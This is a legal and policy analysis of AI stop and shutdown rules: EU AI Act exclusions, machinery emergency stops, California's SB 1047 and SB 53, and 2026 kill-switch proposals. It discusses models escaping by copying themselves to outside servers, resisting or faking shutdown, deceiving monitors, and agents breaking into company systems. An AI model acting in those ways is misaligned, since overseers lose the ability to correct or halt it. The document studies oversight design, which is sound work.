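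This argument is weaker than it first appears. The judges were interpreting existing privacy laws, which already imposed duties on telecommunications companies. With the AI Act, legislators were limiting the scope of a new law, and the EU does not have to regulate every subject it could. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more modestly from the same judgment that the EU Treaty did not require legislators to exempt national security or defence. That seems right, and it weakens the governments' claim that the treaty left no other option.

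The governments' case is stronger for combat than for office work. In a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier on guard duty, the Court held that EU limits on working time do not apply during actual military operations or operational training, but can apply to some ordinary guard duty. By analogy, the Court might well accept that a weapon's abort control is a matter for governments, but be more sceptical of the same argument for a ministry's personnel software.

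Even if the exclusion is valid, it is hard to tell which uses it covers. The Court distinguishes national security from public security by how serious and specific a threat is. A developer can't apply that test when selling a product, because it doesn't know what threats the customer will face. The same system might help an intelligence service investigate a bomb plot and the police investigate a drugs case. ECNL argued that developers will not separate the two uses.

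EU data protection law may still apply when personal data comes from a company, even if the AI Act does not. For example, if an intelligence service fed an airport's passenger images into its own face-recognition system, a regulator might be able to order some of that processing to stop. Such an order would protect people's data, but it would not help an operator halt a malfunctioning machine.

Critics also worry about military technology entering civilian use. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) cites Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi, who says that security agencies routinely use surveillance tools meant for terrorists on street activists. Ajanovic thinks that checking a system when it reaches the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers trained it or what they assumed.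 This objection is serious for training data, which may be secret, but less so for a stop function, because testers can press the button on a finished product and measure what happens. Adding a safe state to a finished drone may still be expensive if its designers did not plan for one.

Defence companies say little about how they keep the military and civilian markets apart. When Besliu asked HENSOLDT, a German company in an EU-funded project on battlefield AI, it referred the questions to the project's coordinator and the EU. HENSOLDT also makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft, though it says nobody has used them for civilian purposes.

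Governments and their defenders reply that military AI already has its own rules. Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. Dutch law also requires the intelligence services to check the quality of their data and use trustworthy algorithms. Constantino and van der Linden accept that these duties may resemble the AI Act's requirements on oversight and accuracy, but point out that other countries may demand less.

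Outsiders have trouble testing this defence of the exclusion because militaries often don't publish their rules. If researchers can't find a rule, they can't tell whether it is secret or doesn't exist. A European army may well require an abort control in every autonomous weapon it buys, but the public has no general way to check. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exclusions similar to the EU's across the countries it studied.

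ECNL's best argument is that the Act's requirements are very basic and mostly concern whether a system is accurate, robust and secure. Soldiers need reliable equipment at least as much as office workers do, so it is odd to drop these requirements where a failure could kill someone. This argument does not address whether the EU has the power to regulate military uses. Governments could accept it and still prefer to write their own rules, because a safe state for a weapon is different from one for a water pump.

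### Funding conditions and guidance

The EU influences autonomous weapons through its budget. The European Defence Fund pays for joint research and development of military equipment, but its 2021 founding regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that offer no possibility of meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against people. The regulation still allows funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

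This is a condition on grants, so a country can build the same weapon with its own money. It also concerns control over the decision to attack, not the ability to stop an attack under way. A weapon whose operator approves each target before launch could satisfy the condition without having an abort control. The condition might not require any human control over a weapon aimed only at equipment, such as an unoccupied radar station.

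The Commission awarded grants to 62 joint projects under the fund's 2024 programme, according to CMS, an international law firm. Besliu describes two of the fund's AI projects, one worth €18 million on AI for settings with little data and another worth €13.5 million on defending military networks from cyber incidents. But no EU institution has the authority to monitor these systems once a project ends. A Commission spokesperson said that the fund is a research and development instrument "and does not go further than that". An army could therefore change how it uses a weapon after the funding stops without any EU institution knowing.

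Guidance for military AI systems is at an early stage. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a white paper from the European Defence Agency, the EU body that helps member states develop military equipment together. Staff from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries and from arms manufacturers such as Thales and MBDA helped write it. It is meant as "food for thought", so no government or company has to follow it.

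The white paper's most relevant recommendation is to use more runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates instead of relying only on tests beforehand. A separate monitor might detect that a drone has left its permitted area and switch it to a simpler controller that brings it home. This would be a better safe state than the one produced by a button that simply cuts power. The paper also recommends a common framework for managing AI risks in defence and a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI. Armies could eventually write these into contracts, but each ministry would remain free to decide whether to do so.

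### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, with more members. Its 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence excludes matters relating to national defence in a single sentence, with no test of exclusive purpose and no rule for systems with both military and civilian uses. This was to be expected, because the organisation's 1949 founding statute already excludes national defence from its work.

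Countries do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights. Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not contain these conditions. A December 2023 draft of the convention would have limited the exemption to "essential" national security interests, as Constantino and van der Linden note, but the final version omits that word.

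The difference hardly matters for stopping a weapon, because the convention has no stop-button requirement. Its closest provision requires each country to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could meet this requirement by considering a ban and deciding against it, and the defence exclusion means it need not consider weapons at all.

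### Emergency stops on machinery

EU machinery law has the most exact stop requirement of the texts discussed here, and it also excludes weapons. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The stop must work in every operating mode and halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Releasing it must not restart the machine.

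The regulation addresses some problems typical of remote weapons. Losing a wireless connection must not create a hazard, and a machine must still be able to stop if its power or network fails after someone has given the stop command. Manufacturers can omit the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. A similar exception would make sense for a missile that is a fraction of a second from impact.

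But Article 2 of the Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, including firearms, and machinery specially designed and built for military or police purposes. The older Machinery Directive also excluded weapons (*Article 1 Scope*). The same exclusions in the regulation will apply to the AI requirements that the Commission must add to it by August 2028.

The machinery exclusion depends on whether the manufacturer designed the product specially for military use, while the AI Act's exclusion depends on how the product is sold and used. An ordinary excavator comes with an emergency stop even if an army buys it, because it was not designed specially for military use. If the police take over a robot built specially for an army, the law still does not require it to have an emergency stop.

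Police machines can also fall outside the stop requirements of both laws. The AI Act covers police work only for uses on its high-risk list, and the Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially built for the police. A police robot that uses AI to steer itself towards a suspected bomb might therefore need neither Article 14's stop button nor the emergency stop that a factory robot must have.

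## California's SB 1047 and the duty to be able to carry out a full shutdown

SB 1047 would have required companies that train the largest AI models to be able to turn them off. Unlike the EU AI Act's stop-button requirement, it would have covered models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of how people later used them. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. While the bill was under consideration, legislators had to decide what responsibility a developer has for copies of a model that other people hold, a question that Article 14 of the EU Act does not address.

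### Which models it covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text, which both houses passed and sent to the governor. To be a "covered model", a model must be trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a cost that the developer reasonably estimates to be more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The company then took on a developer's duties. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

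The bill would have covered few companies at first. Its main computing threshold was roughly ten times what the most advanced models of the time had needed, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June. By September, the leading public models were just below the threshold, according to *Regulating the Future* (2024), a guide to the bill by the law firm Gibson Dunn, which expected the next generation to cross it.

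### The parts of a full shutdown

The enrolled text defines a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model that the developer controls;
- every "covered model derivative" that the developer controls.

A full shutdown means ending a training run and stopping inference for all of the developer's users. It does not include deleting the weights, so the developer could restart the model later, and the bill sets no conditions for doing so.

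Derivatives include exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified without fine-tuning, for instance by connecting them to tools or removing their safeguards. Fine-tuned copies count too, but read literally, the bill treats a copy fine-tuned below the computing threshold as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Most fine-tuning costs far less. A court would probably have closed this gap, since a cheaply fine-tuned copy is arguably still a covered model in its own right.

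The bill does not define "controlled", although much of the duty depends on that term. A developer plainly controls a model that it runs on its own servers. It is less clear whether the developer still controls a copy that it licenses to a customer while keeping only some remote access.

The developer had to have the shutdown capability before it began training the model. This timing makes sense because a model can cause trouble during training and a control is easier to design into a system than to add afterwards. The bill set no time limit beyond requiring that the developer be able to act "promptly". OpenAI's 35 seconds would surely qualify, and a company that needed a day could at least argue that it complied. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, confirms that developers could also choose how to perform a shutdown.

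When carrying out a shutdown, the developer had to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a power company's control room relied on the model, for example, the developer might warn the company first or disconnect it last. This is the closest the bill comes to a safe state, but the developer only had to consider the risk, whereas the EU's stop button must bring a system to a safe halt. The developer might also not know which customers run critical infrastructure, and the bill did not require customers to tell the developer.

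Under the bill, infrastructure was critical only if losing it would have a debilitating effect "in the state". A developer could therefore have ignored an overseas military radar network unless its failure would have endangered California.

### Who would decide to shut down

The bill required each developer to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. It set no minimum list of conditions, so one company might have listed the theft of its weights, and another a model that acted without instructions. The bill gave no official the power to order an immediate shutdown.

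The developer would also have had to implement the protocol "as written", which would have made its conditions more binding than a voluntary pledge. It would have had to publish the protocol with redactions, give the state's Attorney General the full version on request, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. A cautious legal department could still have kept the conditions vague, or changed them and published the new version up to 30 days later.

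The Attorney General could sue over violations. The bill as introduced (State of California, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024) expressly let a court order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights. The enrolled text lists neither remedy, but it allows injunctions and any other relief a court finds appropriate, so a judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown.

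Fines were harder to obtain because they applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that never built a way to shut down its model might therefore have faced an injunction but no fine until the violation led to such harm or threat. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

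### The separate duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 also imposed a shutdown duty on companies that operate large computing clusters, including those that rent them out. None of the laws in force that Perez surveyed imposes such a duty on these companies.

The bill applied to any computing cluster that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, had fast internal networking and could be used to train AI. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would need about twelve days to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a covered model. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to check the customer's identity and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run its models.

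The cloud companies' duty was broader than the developers' in one way, because it covered any model a customer ran on their machines, whoever had trained it. It was vaguer about when to shut down. The February version had required a capability to shut down "in the event of an emergency", but the enrolled text dropped that phrase and named no other trigger, so a cloud company could have built the capability and never used it. Cloud companies also did not have to publish their conditions for a shutdown, and only developers had to consider critical infrastructure.

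The fines would have been small for companies of this size. An operator would have paid up to $50,000 for a first violation, up to $100,000 for a later one, and no more than $10 million in total for related violations.

### From every copy to the developer's copies

Legislators amended the bill's definition of a full shutdown more than once, mostly to exclude model copies that the developer could not reach.

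| Version | What had to stop | Whose copies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February, as introduced | The model, all copies and all derivatives | Those held by "a person", meaning any private individual or organisation |
| 5 June | The model, all copies and all derivatives | Those held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under certain standard licences |
| 18 June, committee proposal | "Any of" the training, the model or its derivatives | The developer's, though the text says so only for derivatives |
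| Enrolled text | "All of" the training, the model and its derivatives | The developer's |

The February wording alarmed people who publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because it seemed to require developers to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. No developer can guarantee this, because even if it ships the weights with software that contains a remote off switch, users can run them with different software. Read literally, the wording would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model's weights unless it had first found the model safe enough to be exempt.

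The June version included an exception meant to solve this, which covered standard licences that the licensor grants to everyone without negotiation. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, called the exception unnecessarily hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the definition needed work and rewrote the duty so that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware that runs a model instead of the model itself. In its analysis, the committee assured open-source developers that the models they download would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The enrolled text completed the fix by limiting the duty to the developer's own copies of the main model and its derivatives.

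The open-weights objection was right about the technology, but it also helps explain why supporters wanted the bill. If nobody can recall a model after its release, the developer has more reason to be careful beforehand. The final text required developers to test a covered model before release and barred them from releasing it if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative, even one made by a stranger, would cause critical harm. The bill used that term for mass casualties and comparable disasters.

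The Chamber also argued that liability should fall on the user who intends harm, because a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. The new definition did not settle this complaint, since developers would still have had to take reasonable care over what others might do with their model weights.

The amendments also widened the shutdown duty in one respect. Under the February version, a developer could avoid the duty by determining that a model had no hazardous capabilities and would not come close to having them. The committee removed a later form of this exemption, partly because it required developers to assess a model before training it. By August, the duty applied to every covered model, though to fewer copies.

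### What it could not stop

Suppose a developer trains a covered model, offers it as a chatbot and publishes the weights. A university downloads them and runs a copy on its own machines. A start-up spends $200,000 fine-tuning another copy and runs it on a few rented cloud servers. A year later, researchers discover that the model can plan effective attacks on power grids, and the developer carries out a full shutdown.

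The chatbot goes offline, and the developer's internal copies and any further training stop. The university's and the start-up's copies keep running. Neither organisation has a shutdown duty of its own, because neither has trained a covered model or fine-tuned one enough to count as a developer. The start-up's cloud provider has no duty towards the start-up either, since a few servers could not train a covered model. The provider could still close the start-up's account under its ordinary terms of service, but nobody could cut off the university in this way.

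The result would be different for a business that rented a cluster large enough to train a covered model and ran its copy there. The cluster's operator would need to be able to shut those machines down, even though the developer no longer controlled the copy. A company that spent $15 million on fine-tuning and passed the computing threshold would itself become a developer with a shutdown duty. Barnett and colleagues' warning about released weights still applies to copies in other countries and on private machines.

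Stolen copies raise the same problem, as would a model that copied itself to outside servers. The committee's analysis took seriously the danger of losing control of autonomous AI, yet a full shutdown would not have stopped an escaped copy, because the developer would no longer control it. The bill dealt with this risk through cybersecurity requirements and a duty to report the theft or escape of weights within 72 hours.

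### Federal contracts and defence suppliers

SB 1047 had no general military exclusion. How it treated government work depended on who had trained the model and what any federal contract required.

The bill allows only a "person" to be a developer, and it defines persons as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. The shutdown duty would therefore not apply to a model that the Defense Department trained on its own.

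A narrower clause covered private suppliers. It exempted a developer's product or service only from duties that would "strictly conflict" with the developer's contract with a federal body, whether that was the Pentagon or a civilian agency such as the Department of Agriculture. Unlike under the EU AI Act, military use alone was not enough for an exemption.

A developer that runs a covered model on its own servers for the Air Force must be able to carry out a full shutdown if the contract does not mention shutdown. If the contract forbids the developer to interrupt the service without the Air Force's consent, the duty probably still applies, because the developer can keep the ability to shut the model down while promising not to use it without consent. The contract would strictly conflict with the duty if it barred the developer from keeping any means of shutting the model down.

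A supplier and a federal agency would write that term themselves, so they could have agreed to remove the state's shutdown duty, possibly in a classified contract that California's Attorney General would never see. But the bill limited this effect to the work under contract. Every other use of the model stayed covered, even if a federal body had already used or trained it, so selling a copy to the Navy would not have exempted a public chatbot that ran on the same model.

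The supplier might not have needed the clause if the model ran on the military's own network, because it would have had no duty to shut down a copy it did not control. Whether a developer can control such a copy later became an issue between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The contract clause applies only to the section on developers, so it does not cover cluster operators, which looks like an oversight. The bill also does not limit "customer" to private customers. A cloud company that rented a large cluster to the Defense Department would apparently have needed the ability to cut the department off, whatever their contract said. The company could still have relied on a general provision that the bill did not apply where federal law overrode it.

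The definition of critical harm has no military exception either, but several of its limits would have helped a defence supplier. It covers four kinds of harm:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious enough crime for a human;
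- other grave harms of comparable severity.

An autonomous weapon that lawfully killed enemy soldiers would probably not meet the third description, because a human who did the same would not be committing a crime. A cyberattack on a foreign power grid would usually fall outside the second, because infrastructure counts as critical only if its loss would badly affect California. The description of nuclear and similar weapons is not limited to effects on California and does not distinguish lawful from unlawful use.

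The definition also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm. A supplier whose model only translated maintenance manuals for a missile crew could rely on this exclusion, but one whose model chose the targets could not. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere does not count either.

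These limits affected whether a supplier could release a model and which risks the supplier's protocol had to address. They did not directly affect the shutdown duty, which applied to every covered model, however harmless it seemed.

Most weapons would have been outside the bill simply because their software takes too little computing power to train. Software that lets a drone recognise a tank, for example, needs only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. A contractor that built a decision-support system on another company's frontier model would not have counted as a developer unless its fine-tuning crossed the bill's thresholds. The shutdown duty would mainly have fallen on the company that developed the model, which might be several contracts away from the people using the weapon.

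### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

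The governor objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so would apply strict rules to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

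Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty in his veto message. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state has no role in regulating AI's national security implications.

His criticism of the thresholds is persuasive for weapons, where a small model can kill people and a huge one might only draft emails. It is weaker against a shutdown duty, because a company that serves a model to millions of users is often the only one able to stop it for all of them at once, and it can't know every setting in which they use it. A rule based on use would work better for safe states, which differ from one product to another, and a law could include both that rule and a shutdown duty.

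In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of companies whose voluntary commitments nobody can enforce. He complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these criticisms in time to amend it. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

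The bill's three sponsoring organisations also criticised the veto. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it a dangerous gamble with public safety, and Sunny Gandhi of the youth group Encode Justice said that young people would bear the consequences. Teri Olle, in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), blamed a wealthy industry's influence. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor, and its president said in CalChamber (2024) that the bill would have stifled innovation.

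The scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, told the public broadcaster KQED that amendments had "watered down" the bill and left its value mainly symbolic. That is too harsh on the shutdown duty, since no developer could have stopped the copies that the amendments exempted.

Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house. The final version had passed the Senate with more than two-thirds but fell six votes short of that in the Assembly, and the legislature let the veto stand. Newsom instead asked a group of experts to help design new safeguards. According to Fortune (2024), the group was led by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener promised to work with the group, and his next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025.

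## California after the veto: SB 53 and the 2026 kill-switch proposal

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. The new law requires the companies behind the largest AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It omits the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to carry out a full shutdown, and no official can order a company to stop a model. California returned to the idea in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies. By November the governor was asking for a kill switch that the state itself could use.

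### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). SB 1047 had the same main computing threshold but added a $100 million cost test. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

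SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. Two of them come close to a stop provision. One is how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, and the other is how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight mechanisms. A developer could address both by describing better monitoring, without mentioning shutdown.

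The developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If a company writes that it will suspend a model under certain conditions and then doesn't, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Companies could still keep these promises vague, as they could have under SB 1047. They can also change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, well below the EU's maximum of 3 percent.

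### When a developer must report a loss of control

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
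- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item covers a model that resists being stopped, but only if the resistance could lead to harm on this scale. The developer must assess and reduce the risk, though the law doesn't say how.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

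- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The emergency office reviews the reports and can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it cannot order the developer to act on them.

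These definitions leave out some failures that a regulator would want to know about. If a model openly ignored a stop command for six hours, its developer would probably not have to report the incident as long as the model deceived and injured no one. The developer might have to report it if the model had faked its own shutdown. An employee who handles safety risks could still warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, since SB 53 bars the company from retaliating.

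### "Lawful activity of the federal government"

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". This is wider than a military exclusion because it covers the FBI as well as the Air Force, but narrower because it does not exempt the model or its developer. A developer that sells one model to both the public and the Pentagon must still publish a framework for that model, but can leave lawful federal activity out of the risks it assesses.

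The exclusion probably matters most for nuclear weapons. A government laboratory might use a frontier model to help maintain warheads, and expert-level help with nuclear weapons is first on the law's list of catastrophic risks. Without the exclusion, the developer might have to treat the laboratory's ordinary work as a potential catastrophe.

The exclusion makes less difference to a decision-support system. Suppose the Air Force uses a frontier model to propose targets, an officer approves one, and the strike lawfully kills 60 people. The exclusion applies, but the strike would probably fall outside the definition anyway, because a human supervised the decision and the model did not evade control. If the same system made smaller errors across hundreds of strikes, each incident might fall below the threshold of 50 casualties.

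A loss of control is harder to classify. If a model evades its military operators, the evasion is hardly an activity of the federal government, since nobody in government chose it, though the supplier could reply that the operation as a whole was lawful. SB 53 doesn't settle the question, but its reporting duty partly avoids it by treating loss of control that causes injury as a separate kind of incident, defined without reference to catastrophic risk. Read literally, the law would require a developer to notify California if its model escaped an Air Force crew's control and injured one person.

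In practice, California might never hear about the incident. Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's federal contract or where federal law overrides it. A contract or federal secrecy rule that forbade the company to disclose the incident would probably remove the duty to report it. The developer might not know about the incident if the model ran on a classified network.

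The exclusion does not cover other armed forces, such as a foreign ally's army or the California National Guard when it is under the governor's command.

SB 53 contains no shutdown duty, so the exclusion currently affects only assessments and reports. It would matter much more if a later law used the same definition to trigger a shutdown order, because the state could not cite the dangers of lawful military use as grounds for switching a model off.

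### The executive order of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Governor Newsom responded on 18 September with an executive order on AI safety. The preamble to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols.

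The order asked state agencies for recommendations but did not require any company to install a kill switch. Some of the measures it told them to consider had been in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out. The order also sped up two laws Newsom had just signed. SB 813 sets up a system for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

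Newsom asked how companies and the state could ensure that a dangerous model was shut down before it caused more harm. His question about the state's role was new, because SB 1047 had let each developer decide when to act. One proposal under consideration would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Another would place independent reviewers inside those companies.

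Newsom named four advisers on 23 September:

- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive and the first White House Chief Digital Officer;
- Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on AI alignment and the design of regulation;
- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting head of the White House science office;
- Rob Reich of Stanford University, who studies the governance of new technology.

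Goldman said the order addressed some of the hardest questions in the field, including "whether a model can be reliably shut down". The official biographies of the four list no military experience, which may matter if a future law has to address defence contracts.

### The recommendations of November 2026

California's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November, after consulting the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services. The recommendations would add two separate stop provisions to state law, one requiring developers to show that they can shut down their models and the other allowing the state to order a shutdown. The table compares the main proposals with SB 53.

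| Subject | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down a model | No duty | Developers of large AI systems must demonstrate it |
| Shutdown ordered by the state | No power | Allowed in an emergency |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Deadline when danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent testing | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | Mandatory during training, development and deployment |
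| Whistleblowers protected | Employees who handle safety risks | Contractors and former employees too |
| AI that designs its own successor | No limit | The state may cap it |

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) gives "the state" the power to order a shutdown. The Office of Emergency Services would be the natural choice to hold that power because it already receives the incident reports. The office would need technical staff who could judge a company's account of an emergency within hours.

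The state's power applies only when an AI system poses an imminent danger and its developer is unable or unwilling to contain it, according to Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. This makes the power a last resort, which should reassure companies that respond quickly on their own.

If a developer refuses to shut down a model, the state can order it to do so. But if the developer has tried and failed, another order to the same company would achieve little, and the state would need to order whoever owns the servers to shut the model down. To cover that case, a new law would need something like SB 1047's duty on computing clusters.

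The duty to demonstrate a working shutdown may be more useful than the shutdown order. The recommendations call for "verified" containment protocols, so a company could not just describe its controls. Newsweek notes that the report outlines several layers of intervention instead of a single on-off switch. A developer might first cut an agent's internet access, then suspend some users, and stop inference for everyone only if those steps failed.

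The verifiers will need some independence from the companies. Rif Saurous of the AI evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

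The proposals differ in which companies they cover. The baseline safety standards would apply to every AI developer, but only developers of large systems would have to demonstrate a shutdown. The announcement applies the emergency order to "dangerous systems", which could include a small model. A bill would have to choose between these approaches.

The announcement's summary of the proposals makes no exception for federal or military customers. Legislators might add one by copying SB 53's clause on federal contracts, which would affect emergency orders more than it affects reporting. If a supplier had promised the Air Force never to interrupt its service, an order to shut the model down would strictly conflict with the contract. The contract could then prevent the state from using the kill switch, although the supplier would still have to build one.

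### Federal pre-emption

The main legal objection is that AI regulation belongs to the federal government. Federal law overrides state law where Congress says so or where the two conflict, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending package. Government Technology reported that while the proposal was pending, a group of experts appointed by Newsom released a report arguing that states could write rules suited to their own residents and still leave room for federal action. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

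Trump then ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that a particular law is invalid.

In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and even a moral duty to protect their citizens. This is a good argument against having no regulation, but it does not show that a court would uphold a particular state power. Newsom has asked Congress and the president to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

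Some members of Congress favour federal rules that would leave room for stricter state laws. On 19 November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes a federal power to stop dangerous models. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Jacobs described it as a floor that lets states go further. The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, would have kept states from enforcing their own rules.

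State and federal disclosure rules can coexist more easily than state and federal shutdown powers. A company can send the same incident report to both governments, and SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. But if California ordered a company to switch off a model that a federal agency lawfully required it to keep running, the company could not obey both. California's case would be weakest if the agency were the Defense Department, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations.

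A California shutdown order would also affect people outside the state. Limiting a shutdown to Californians might be as difficult as sorting users by nationality was for Anthropic in June 2026, and a limited shutdown would make little sense for an agent that can attack computers anywhere. Other states could object that California had decided for them. California could answer that it is regulating companies on its own territory, which is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the executive order.

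### Whether a shutdown order would work

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Even a lawful order could fail, because officials might have trouble finding the computers and many data centres have their own backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

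Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials have already identified. If the companies involved refused to help, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, with a power cut as a weak fallback. They criticise existing proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

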